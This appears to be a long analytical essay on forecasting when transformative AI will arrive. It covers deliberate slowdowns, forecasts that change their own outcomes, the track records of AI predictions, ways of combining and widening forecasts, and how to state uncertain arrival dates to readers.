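Competition between countries limits even the people who want a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants a federal law that would set speed limits for the whole American industry, coordination with China, and continued export controls. His "pacing" could therefore mean a delay of months, whereas the international pause that Lifland and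 colleagues want could last for years.

### Putting a number on it

The most direct estimate comes from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. Macroscopic Ventures, which Oscar's post represents, asked the Centre's forecasters how likely deliberate pacing was to delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI. They gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind, voluntary or not, would delay it by a year or more.

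The forecasters disagreed a lot about the details:

- Some thought that existing voluntary measures might already have caused a one-month delay.
- Four put the chance of at least a month's delay from American government action at 25–30%, and four put it at 55–70%. Those in the lower group tended to expect AI sooner, which leaves the government less time.
- Given a one-year delay, their chances that it would become a two-year delay ranged from 17% to 80%. Much of this came from disagreement about how quickly China would catch up and whether it would join an agreement.

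They expected a long slowdown to need government action, perhaps after a catastrophe caused by AI. State governments seemed more likely to try than the federal government, but less able to cause a major delay. A federal slowdown would need the president's support or a two-thirds majority in both chambers of Congress.

The 19% seems reasonable. The current White House is unlikely to impose a year's delay, and the companies are unlikely to agree to one on their own, but a serious accident could quickly change both. Oscar advises against deferring to the panel completely, and its members may have underestimated how a short pause could give people time to arrange a longer one.

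Oscar also combined the panel's delays with the November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues. Adding pacing moved the median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI 7 to 9 months later. The panel's median delay is only about 4 months, but a few very long delays raise the average to about 8. When the arrival date is very uncertain, adding an uncertain delay moves the median date by roughly the average delay rather than the median one.

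A shift of 7 to 9 months can change a near-term forecast a lot. Oscar gives the example of someone who thinks Top-Expert-Dominating AI has about an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without pacing, and who might lower that to about 60% with pacing. Arrival by that date would go from "highly likely" to "likely", even though the chance of a year's delay is only about one in five.

The group's 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 falls too. A delay of a year or more would push its arrival to 2028 or later in practically every case, so a 19% chance of such a delay lowers the range to about 28–53%. The possibility of shorter delays would lower it further.

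Both calculations assume that a deliberate slowdown is equally likely whether AI progress is fast or slow. If fast progress makes governments and companies more likely to slow development, they will prevent more of the early arrivals, and the true figures are lower.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AI can affect when AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues followed their prediction for 2027 with a call for an industry-wide pause. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano made a similar call when he warned of a possible AI takeover within a year. If enough people act on such warnings, the predicted events won't happen when forecast.

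Publishing a forecast can change the chance of a slowdown enough to make an honestly calculated forecast wrong. Suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by the deadline without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 10%, the overall probability is 73%. Now suppose politicians read the forecast, and every 10 percentage points in the published figure add 6 points to the chance of a slowdown. Publishing 73% would then raise the chance of a slowdown to about 54% and lower the overall probability to about 42%.

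| Published forecast | Chance of a slowdown after publication | Real chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 73% |
| 73% | 54% | 42% |
| 51% | 41% | 51% |

Publishing a forecast of 73% makes it wrong, because politicians react to it. Only a forecast of about 51% is still correct after they react. To find that number, the forecaster has to predict the reaction as well as the technology, and nobody has good data on how strongly governments respond to AI forecasts.

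Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Investors who expect transformative AI soon may pay for more data centres, and a government that expects a rival to build it first may start its own programme. OpenAI's statement notes that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Suppose a milestone would have a 40% chance without any published forecast, and every 10 points in a published forecast raise that chance by 3 points. Publishing a forecast of 57% would then raise the chance by about 17 points, making the forecast correct.

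One forecaster usually has much less influence than in these examples. But forecasts that agree with each other and get a lot of attention could affect the pace of AI development, and the same forecast can have opposite effects. A prediction that transformative AI will arrive in 2027 might persuade Congress to slow American companies down and persuade another country to speed up.

This condition makes forecasts hard to score. If a deliberate slowdown happens, a forecast that assumed none is neither right nor wrong. It would be unfair to count it as a failure, especially if it helped cause the slowdown, and just as misleading to count it as a success because people took it seriously.

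Even the forecasts that remain can mislead. In the example of the 100 worlds, 50% is the correct probability that AI would arrive if nobody intervened. Someone who checks the forecast only in worlds without a slowdown will see AI arrive in 38% of them, and may conclude that the forecaster was overconfident. As with collapse, nobody can check what would have happened in the other worlds without a slowdown.

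A forecaster can make scoring easier by publishing three probabilities: the chance of a slowdown, the chance of arrival with one, and the chance of arrival without one. The forecaster should also say how long a delay has to be before it counts. The three probabilities combine into an unconditional forecast, which anyone can score whatever happens. For short delays, extending the deadline by the length of the delay might be simpler than voiding the forecast. A six-week halt would move a deadline from the end of December 2027 to the middle of February 2028. That works only if people can agree on how much time was lost, and the Swift Centre's forecasters were already unsure how much delay the existing measures had caused.

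## How much should past errors and present disagreement widen a forecast?

Forecasters have been wrong about AI in both directions. Many predicted dates for human-level AI were decades too early, while most of the recent forecasts of what AI could do within a year or two underestimated progress. A forecaster has to decide whether this record is a reason to move a forecast earlier, move it later or widen it.

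### Predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it.

Many other people have chosen dates about that far away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 34% gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the rest. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. One explanation they considered is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too distant for a failed prediction to hurt their career. They concluded that forecasters should be far more uncertain.

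Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they took to mark experts probably recorded how each person had arrived at a date. Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of the predictions from people working specifically on AGI, but 27% of those from other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but they suggest that people who work on AGI are more optimistic about it.

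Failures like Simon's are weaker evidence against early dates than they seem. Until human-level AI exists, only predictions that are too early can fail, so every prediction that had come due by 2012 was bound to be a failure. People who publish predictions may also be unusually optimistic. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction.

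The early record is better evidence against precise dates. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) found in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

### Forecasts of the next few years

Forecasts of benchmark scores are a fairer test because they can be checked within months and can turn out too high or too low. In October 2026, Todd compared his own and others' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. The table gives several of his comparisons, along with the time-horizon forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

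| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd, August 2025 | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves an open maths problem of Millennium Prize standing | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 | September 2026 |
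| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

Todd traced his misses to two main mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%. His forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both.

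AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. The AI researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late, and Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The expert panel did somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median date from 17 forecasters was December 2035, though that question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

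The panel's time-horizon forecast shows how people fall behind a trend. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. That is close to the long-run average but much slower than the recent pace. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Counted in doublings, that was nearly 90% of the growth the experts had expected by December.

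The same experts gave AI an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, which would happen by the autumn of 2027 at the pace implied by their forecast for 2026. Either they expected growth to slow sharply or they didn't compare their two answers.

A good general record at forecasting didn't prevent such errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so by then, and subject experts had given it 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups also expected machines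 that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much in 2024 as they did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI capabilities as having surprised experts consistently for over a decade, but the full record is more mixed:

- Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers with events up to 2023, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall.
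- An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.
- Epoch AI reports that 421 forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, had a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025. The real score was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about one coding benchmark and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity one.
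- Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

The clearest error is therefore underestimating how fast AI improves on well-defined tests. Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have sometimes been too low and sometimes too high. The 421 forecasters expected three leading AI companies to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, about half the actual $30.4 billion. But they also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

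### How accurate was AI 2027?

Unlike most forecasts, AI 2027 overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing each measure's actual change with its predicted change. A pace of 100% means that progress is on schedule, and 50% means that it is half as fast as predicted.

The scenario's predictions varied in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026. The AI Futures Project raised this estimate to 70–90% in August.

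Some of that increase may come from changes in the grading. The August version left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench Verified, which had been one of the slowest measures. The result also depends on the method of averaging. In February, the median of the individual predictions was 84% of the scenario's pace, compared with about 65% when Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions first.

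In AI 2027, published in April 2025, AI begins to take over AI research around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and this shift starts at the end of 2027. At 70% it starts in October 2027, and at 90% in March 2027. These dates assume that the same pace applies to every later step. The graded predictions concern revenue, benchmarks and early AI agents, so they don't test the scenario's claim that automated research will lead to superintelligence within a year.

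A pace below 100% does not mean that the forecasters were overconfident. They built the scenario around a modal date rather than a median, and a forecaster whose median is later than their mode should expect events to run behind such a scenario more often than not.

### Are benchmark results evidence about arrival dates?

In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to make bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, so the benchmark results gave little reason to prefer either group's arrival dates. Similarly, in the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks such as human extinction.

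How much someone should update depends on why they expected a late date. A forecaster who thought AI would take until the 2040s to do advanced mathematics has to update a lot. One who, like Erdil, doubts that benchmarks measure the abilities that matter can accept every result in the table and update very little. That position is coherent, but if no benchmark result would change a forecaster's mind, they should name something else that would, such as revenue or the share of real jobs that AI can do.

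Test scores can overstate how much useful work a model can do. A commenter on an AI Futures Project post describes a METR finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. When maintainers judged the work, one Claude model's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. That drop is 2.6 doublings, or around ten months of progress at four months per doubling. If the gap stays the same size, usefulness will trail the benchmark by about ten months but grow just as fast, and if the gap widens, the delay will grow too.

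Whether AI is transformative depends on how capable systems affect the world, and benchmarks provide even less evidence about that. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about the economic effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do, rather than about how fast it will arrive. Even a perfect forecast of every benchmark would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

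Revenue from AI is probably the best evidence against the view that AI will remain impressive but not very useful, because customers pay for work they value. It grew nearly fivefold in 2025. But revenue of $100 billion a year is still only about a thousandth of the world economy, so it can't show how quickly AI would transform the rest.

### The case for a broad distribution

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He starts from the fact that well-informed people have disagreed about AI for years and still do. Someone who chooses a narrow range of dates has to believe that almost everyone whose forecast falls outside it is wrong, including people from other fields who may know things that this person doesn't. When two equally good forecasters disagree, each should expect the other to be right about half the time.

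Ord also pointed out that individual experts have broad distributions. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2028 and his median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord suggested that a mix of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil would be a reasonable approach for readers. Those forecasts had very different medians, but they overlapped a great deal.

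His own median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He was forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gave it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. If the upper half of his distribution has a typical long-tailed shape, the probability does not reach 80% until the 2070s.

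*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives an idea of how much disagreement should widen a forecast. Across all its questions, about half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts. For a mixture of forecasts, the variances add:

total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasts' means

If the two parts are equal, the total variance is twice that of a typical individual forecast, and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. So an expert who fully accepted Ord's argument would widen a typical forecast by about 40%. The increase might be larger for arrival dates, on which experts disagree especially strongly.

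Ord's argument applies fully only among people who are equally reliable, and forecasters of AI are not. In the 2022 tournament, the subject experts gave the AI results that occurred two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Such records are a reason to trust some forecasters more than others, although the records mostly concern benchmarks.

The evidence has also changed since Ord wrote. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier after METR's November report. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports on experts who now say that superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027. This should move a broad distribution earlier, but probably not make it narrow. The people who revised their forecasts were largely reacting to the same report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain. Raising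 Ord's probability of transformative AI within five years from 20% to 80% would take evidence that is 16 times as likely if it arrives in that time as if it doesn't.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with most of Ord's argument but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. When he replied, he gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people are preparing for it, and that plans are easier to make for a world much like today's. Preparation for early arrival would also remain useful if AI came later.

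This is a disagreement about planning rather than probability. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and an hour spent preparing for the scenario that happens does five times as much good if that scenario is early arrival. The expected value of an hour is then 0.2 × 5 = 1 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival, so preparing for early arrival is worth more even though it's less likely. Ord accepted that people should insure against early arrival, but thought that those already working on AI risk might be neglecting slow projects. A book that takes five years to have an effect, for example, keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a one-in-five chance that it comes too late. Both views can be right, but acting as if AI will arrive soon is not a reason to report a higher probability that it will.

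### Averaging forecasters who disagree

Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 95% chance by some date and another gives it 20%. If w is the weight on the first, the average is

w × 95% + (1 − w) × 20%

| Weight on the 95% forecast | Average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% |

The average reaches 80% only when the first forecaster gets 80% of the weight. A little scepticism is enough to rule out "highly likely". If a reader gives a quarter of the weight to a forecaster who says 20%, the average can't exceed 80% even if everyone else says 100%, because 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100% = 80%.

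This kind of average suits a reader who thinks that one of the forecasters has the right model but doesn't know which. The weights are then the probabilities that each model is right. Averaging the logarithms of the odds may be more sensible when the forecasters have different evidence and both are partly right. This method gives extreme forecasts more influence. With equal weights it produces 69% instead of 57.5%, and giving the first forecaster only 64% of the weight brings the result to 80%. Since the choice of method can change the answer by more than ten points, anyone who combines forecasts should state which method they used.

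A reader who starts by trusting both forecasters equally can use their records to set the weights. The first gets 80% of the weight if their past forecasts gave four times as much probability to what happened as the second's did. This ratio is hard to judge from the tournament because rapid progress in language models drove all four of its AI results. If the results are treated as independent, the experts' forecasts gave the whole set about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters' did, and the experts get 98% of the weight. If they are treated as a single result with the average ratio of 2.8, the experts get 74%.

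Forecasters also influence each other. Suppose one person gives a 95% chance on their own evidence and four others would each give 40% on theirs, but the four move halfway towards the first out of respect, to 67.5%. The published forecasts then average 73%, while the independent forecasts would have averaged 51%. Greenblatt says he publishes probabilities close to his own view, before adjusting for other people's, to avoid this problem. After adjusting, his distribution is somewhat wider and has a later median.

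Averaging forecasts usually helps. In the tournament, the median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But they didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, so a large group can share an error that averaging doesn't remove.

### Allowing for a model that may be wrong

A model's output includes only the uncertainty that its builders put into it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model, using Brendan Halstead's inputs, put the chance of an Automated Coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. If the model's probability rose evenly between those dates, it reached 80% in about mid-2032, so his adjustment delayed the 80% date by about two and a half years.

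An allowance of this kind amounts to averaging the model with whatever the forecaster would believe if it were wrong. If e is the chance that the model is badly wrong,

final probability = (1 − e) × model's probability + e × probability if the model is wrong

Halstead didn't use this formula, but his figures fit a 25% chance that the model is wrong and, if it is, a 30% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035. For 2030, that gives 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. Writing the allowance this way makes it easier to dispute one part of it. A critic might accept the 25% chance that the model is wrong but think that 30% is too low for the cases where it is.

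Halstead had reasons to expect both earlier and later arrival. The model didn't use measurements of AI's research taste to predict dates, and early results suggested that AI already matched human experts on some tasks, which would make arrival earlier. But AI's poor judgment or unreliable behaviour might hold back its coding. His input data were also rough and out of date, and he thought that factors nobody had considered would probably make arrival later. The ten-point cut was his overall judgment after weighing all of these.

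Eli Lifland made a similar allowance for unknown mistakes, and a separate one because high-quality training data might run short. He had also adjusted the forecast of an earlier model, which predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, while his own median was 2030. By August he thought 2030 had been closer to the truth. Three months later, METR's finding suggested that the newer model had forecast progress that was too slow.

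### When to shift a forecast and when to widen it

Widening a forecast raises the chance of both very early and very late arrival. In an invented example, the original forecast has a median of three years from now and an 80% interval from one to nine years. A wider forecast has the same median but an 80% interval from six months to eighteen years. In a shifted forecast, every waiting time in the original is longer by the same proportion, and the median is five years. In all three, the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed.

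| Forecast | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 6 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 50% | 79% | 92% |
| Wider | 22% | 50% | 69% | 81% |
| Shifted later | 3% | 28% | 58% | 79% |

The wider forecast more than doubles the chance of arrival within a year, but arrival takes nearly ten years to become "highly likely" instead of just over six. Someone who responds to uncertainty only by lowering the probability of early arrival has shifted the forecast later, and needs evidence that the original forecast was too early.

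A forecaster has such evidence when they know of a specific factor that the model omits, or when past errors have mostly gone one way for a reason that still applies. For example, forecasters who still extrapolate the slower trend from before 2024 should move their benchmark forecasts earlier, and should do the same with their forecast of an Automated Coder if it depends on the same abilities. But the benchmark record gives little reason to expect the step from capable AI to a transformed economy sooner, since forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or jobs by now.

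When past errors have gone both ways, or nobody knows what caused them, a forecaster should widen the forecast but leave the median where it is. Kokotajlo's dates moved later for a couple of years after 2023, then earlier at each update in 2026. Changes of that size give good reason to distrust an interval only a year or two wide, but they don't show which way the next change will go. An AI Futures Project author told a reader that another year of data should on average reduce the uncertainty, but might increase it if arrival began to look further off, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

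Some track records justify both moving a forecast later and widening it. Todd found that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen, or one to three times as long. In January 2025 they expected AGI in two to five years. Multiplying the shorter figure by one and the longer by three gives a later and much wider range of two to fifteen years, or 2027 to 2040. The rule is less reliable over such a long period, because Todd tested it only on forecasts for the next 18 months.

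A forecaster should also correct for each error only once. Todd had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025, so moving his newer forecasts earlier because of the old misses would correct for them twice. The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues already include a large response to METR's finding, so a reader who thinks the group was too slow in August has no reason to move those dates earlier again.

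## How should an uncertain arrival date be stated?

Many people who hear a forecast will remember only one year from it, even if the forecaster gave a wide distribution. That year may be the most probable one, the median, or the earliest one the forecaster takes seriously. Any of these can be decades before the date by which the milestone becomes highly likely.

### What a single year leaves out

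Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, described earlier, had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Its most probable year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Toby Ord used this forecast to show how little one number conveys, and converted it into US presidential terms:

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival during it | Arrived by the end of it |
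|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later, or never | 24% | |

Ord thought almost everyone would take "four years", the time to the median, to mean three to five years. Those two years cover only about half of the next presidential term, so the chance that AI arrives during them is well below 35%.

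The most likely arrival date depends on how the forecaster divides up time. The most probable year falls in the current term, but the most probable term is the next one, because it has four years at about 8.8% a year, while the current term had only three years left at about 9.3% a year. A government that planned only for the most probable term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

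Ord imagined a policy-maker hearing all this and concluding that Kokotajlo had no idea when AI would arrive, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord considered this a better summary than "four years", but it undersells the forecast, because a government can still plan around a 63% chance that AI arrives by January 2033.

Single dates can also mislead people who subtract one from another. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland said that his median arrival dates for an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI were three years apart, but that his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because in some possible futures the second step takes a decade or more, which pushes the later median date back without changing the median gap much.

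### How people read AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its scenario as a best guess, but also as "one of many possible futures". In the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 and that other team members had later medians. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most probable year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a one-in-five chance that things would go at least that fast.

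Many people read the title as a firm prediction. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed errors in press coverage of its newer forecasts. *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. Several outlets had also compared the old most probable year with a new median, which exaggerated how much Kokotajlo had changed his mind:

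| Comparison | Earlier | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable year with most probable year | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | Late 2030 | 2–3 years |
| Most probable year with median | 2027 | Late 2030 | 3–4 years |

The AI Futures Project accepted that the comparison was tricky, since it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most probable year very prominently. In November 2025, more than seven months after publishing the scenario, it had added a note saying that 2027 was the most probable year and that the medians were somewhat later. It also wrote to each publication about the errors. Only one replied, and it denied any error.

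In the discussion under Ord's essay, a critic asked why people with medians of 2028 and 2031 would set their scenario in 2027, and called the choice a bit disingenuous. One of the scenario's authors replied that the most probable year, 2027, is a fair choice if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. That year had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and moving a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. Another commenter compared the scenario to a project plan, whose listed steps might add up to four months even though the planner expects the project to take six, because nobody knows which delays will happen.

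The critic replied that the public would hear only the date. If 2027 passed uneventfully, people would dismiss the authors as always wrong and miss their point. The critic thought a scenario set between 2028 and 2030 would have stayed relevant for longer. Someone else answered that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious risk that may come sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%.

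The authors' percentile rule is very permissive. Applied to Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, it would allow a scenario set anywhere from about 2028 to after 2037, so whether the choice is fair depends almost entirely on how openly the authors explain it. The comparison with a project plan is a good reason to leave random delays out of a scenario, but it's also a reason not to name the scenario after the year in which it happens. Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on the date more than the authors expected. He still thought that many readers had moved in the right direction, towards thinking that AI could arrive quickly.

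The same problem returned in November 2026. The title of the update by Lifland and colleagues, quoted earlier, put the intelligence explosion in 2027, while the text only called a Superhuman AI Researcher "likely" that year. Tadepalli correctly quoted their 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027, but summed it up as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. That range is centred on even odds, so it is a weak basis for predicting even Top-Expert-Dominating AI by then. The project defines superintelligence as a harder milestone, at which AI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median human.

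According to the headline of Croxton's article, superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which is true whether the chance is 5% or 60%. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI only about a 10% chance of arriving by some point in 2027, and a similar headline would have fitted his forecast too.

### Do readers understand probability words?

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how people understand the probability words used by the UN climate panel, the IPCC. They showed 13 sentences, most of them word for word from a climate report, to 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability that the report's authors meant. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also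 open the panel's table of definitions. A third saw the panel's own numerical range beside each probability word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

Without numbers in the text, the volunteers' estimates were too close to 50%. The panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10% and "very likely" for those above 90%. The volunteers' median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, and a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Adding numbers to the sentences lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17% and reduced the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%.

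Later studies found the same pattern in other groups. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, estimates were too close to 50%, and putting numbers beside the words helped. *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) found that people's readings of the words were related to their ideology and their views on climate change, but that numbers helped regardless of those views. If the same is true of AI, a sceptic and an enthusiast may read "highly likely" differently even when they trust the forecaster equally.

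Numbers help readers most when they appear right beside the probability word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested four formats on 924 people, using statements from American intelligence reports. The range each person gave for a word overlapped with the official range by an average of 32% when no numbers were shown and 66% when numbers followed the word in brackets. A link to a table and a pop-up that appeared when readers hovered over the word helped much less. In Budescu's large study, readers had opened the linked table only one time in eight. Sherman Kent wanted a table of odds at the back of every intelligence estimate, but readers probably wouldn't have looked at that either.

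Even with numbers in brackets, readers disagree a lot about what the words mean, partly because official definitions can clash with ordinary usage. Budescu recommends setting the ranges to match what people already think the words mean, and letting authors give a narrower range when their evidence supports it. In the 2009 experiment, the typical reader's own range for "very likely" was 23 percentage points wide when the text gave the official range, and 11 points wide when it gave a narrower one.

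Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the 2009 answers in *Never say "Not"* and found that negative wording made people's judgments worse. "A 10% chance by 2030" is therefore probably safer than "unlikely by 2030".

So readers tend to take a probability word as less certain than its author meant, and a named year as more certain. If they read that "transformative AI is highly likely by 2035", they may underestimate the probability and still treat 2035 as the expected date. Including the numerical probability in the sentence should help with the first error. We don't know whether it helps with the second, because these experiments asked people about the probability of single statements and never showed them a range of possible dates.

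### Comparing the formats

The same forecast can look very different depending on how it is stated. These are several ways to state Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, with the 25th and 75th percentiles estimated from the figures for presidential terms.

| Format | The forecast in that format | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable year | 2028 | There is a 73% chance of a later arrival |
| Median | 2030 | Readers may expect arrival close to that year |
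| 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | About 2028, 2030 and 2036 | Half of the probability lies outside the range |
| The same, plus the 10th and 90th | 2027, 2028, 2030, 2036, after 2050 | Five dates are hard to remember |
| Probability by a fixed date | 63% by January 2033 | Readers learn nothing about other dates |
| Full curve | The whole distribution | It takes time to explain |
| Plain sentence | It could come next year, will probably come by 2033, but might take until after 2050 | The words need numbers |

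A commenter under Ord's essay suggested giving three or five percentiles, since American colleges already publish the 25th and 75th percentiles of their students' test scores. The person who had asked for advice doubted this would work with friends, and thought three numbers would confuse over 90% of people more than two numbers would. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

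Ord's sentence is easy to remember and includes both an early and a late date. But someone who thinks arrival before 2030 has a 2% chance and someone who thinks it has a 40% chance could both say they "can't rule it out". His forecast would be hardly longer with numbers: "about a 20% chance within five years, and slightly better than even by 2040".

A curve showing the chance of arrival in each year draws attention to its peak, which is 2028 in Kokotajlo's forecast. A cumulative curve shows the chance of arrival by each date, so readers can look up whichever date matters to them.

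For most purposes, it seems best to give the probability of arrival by each of two or three fixed dates. "28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037" conveys most of Kokotajlo's forecast, and readers don't need to understand percentiles. People can also score each probability later, which they can't do with a median alone.

### Should the headline be the 10% date?

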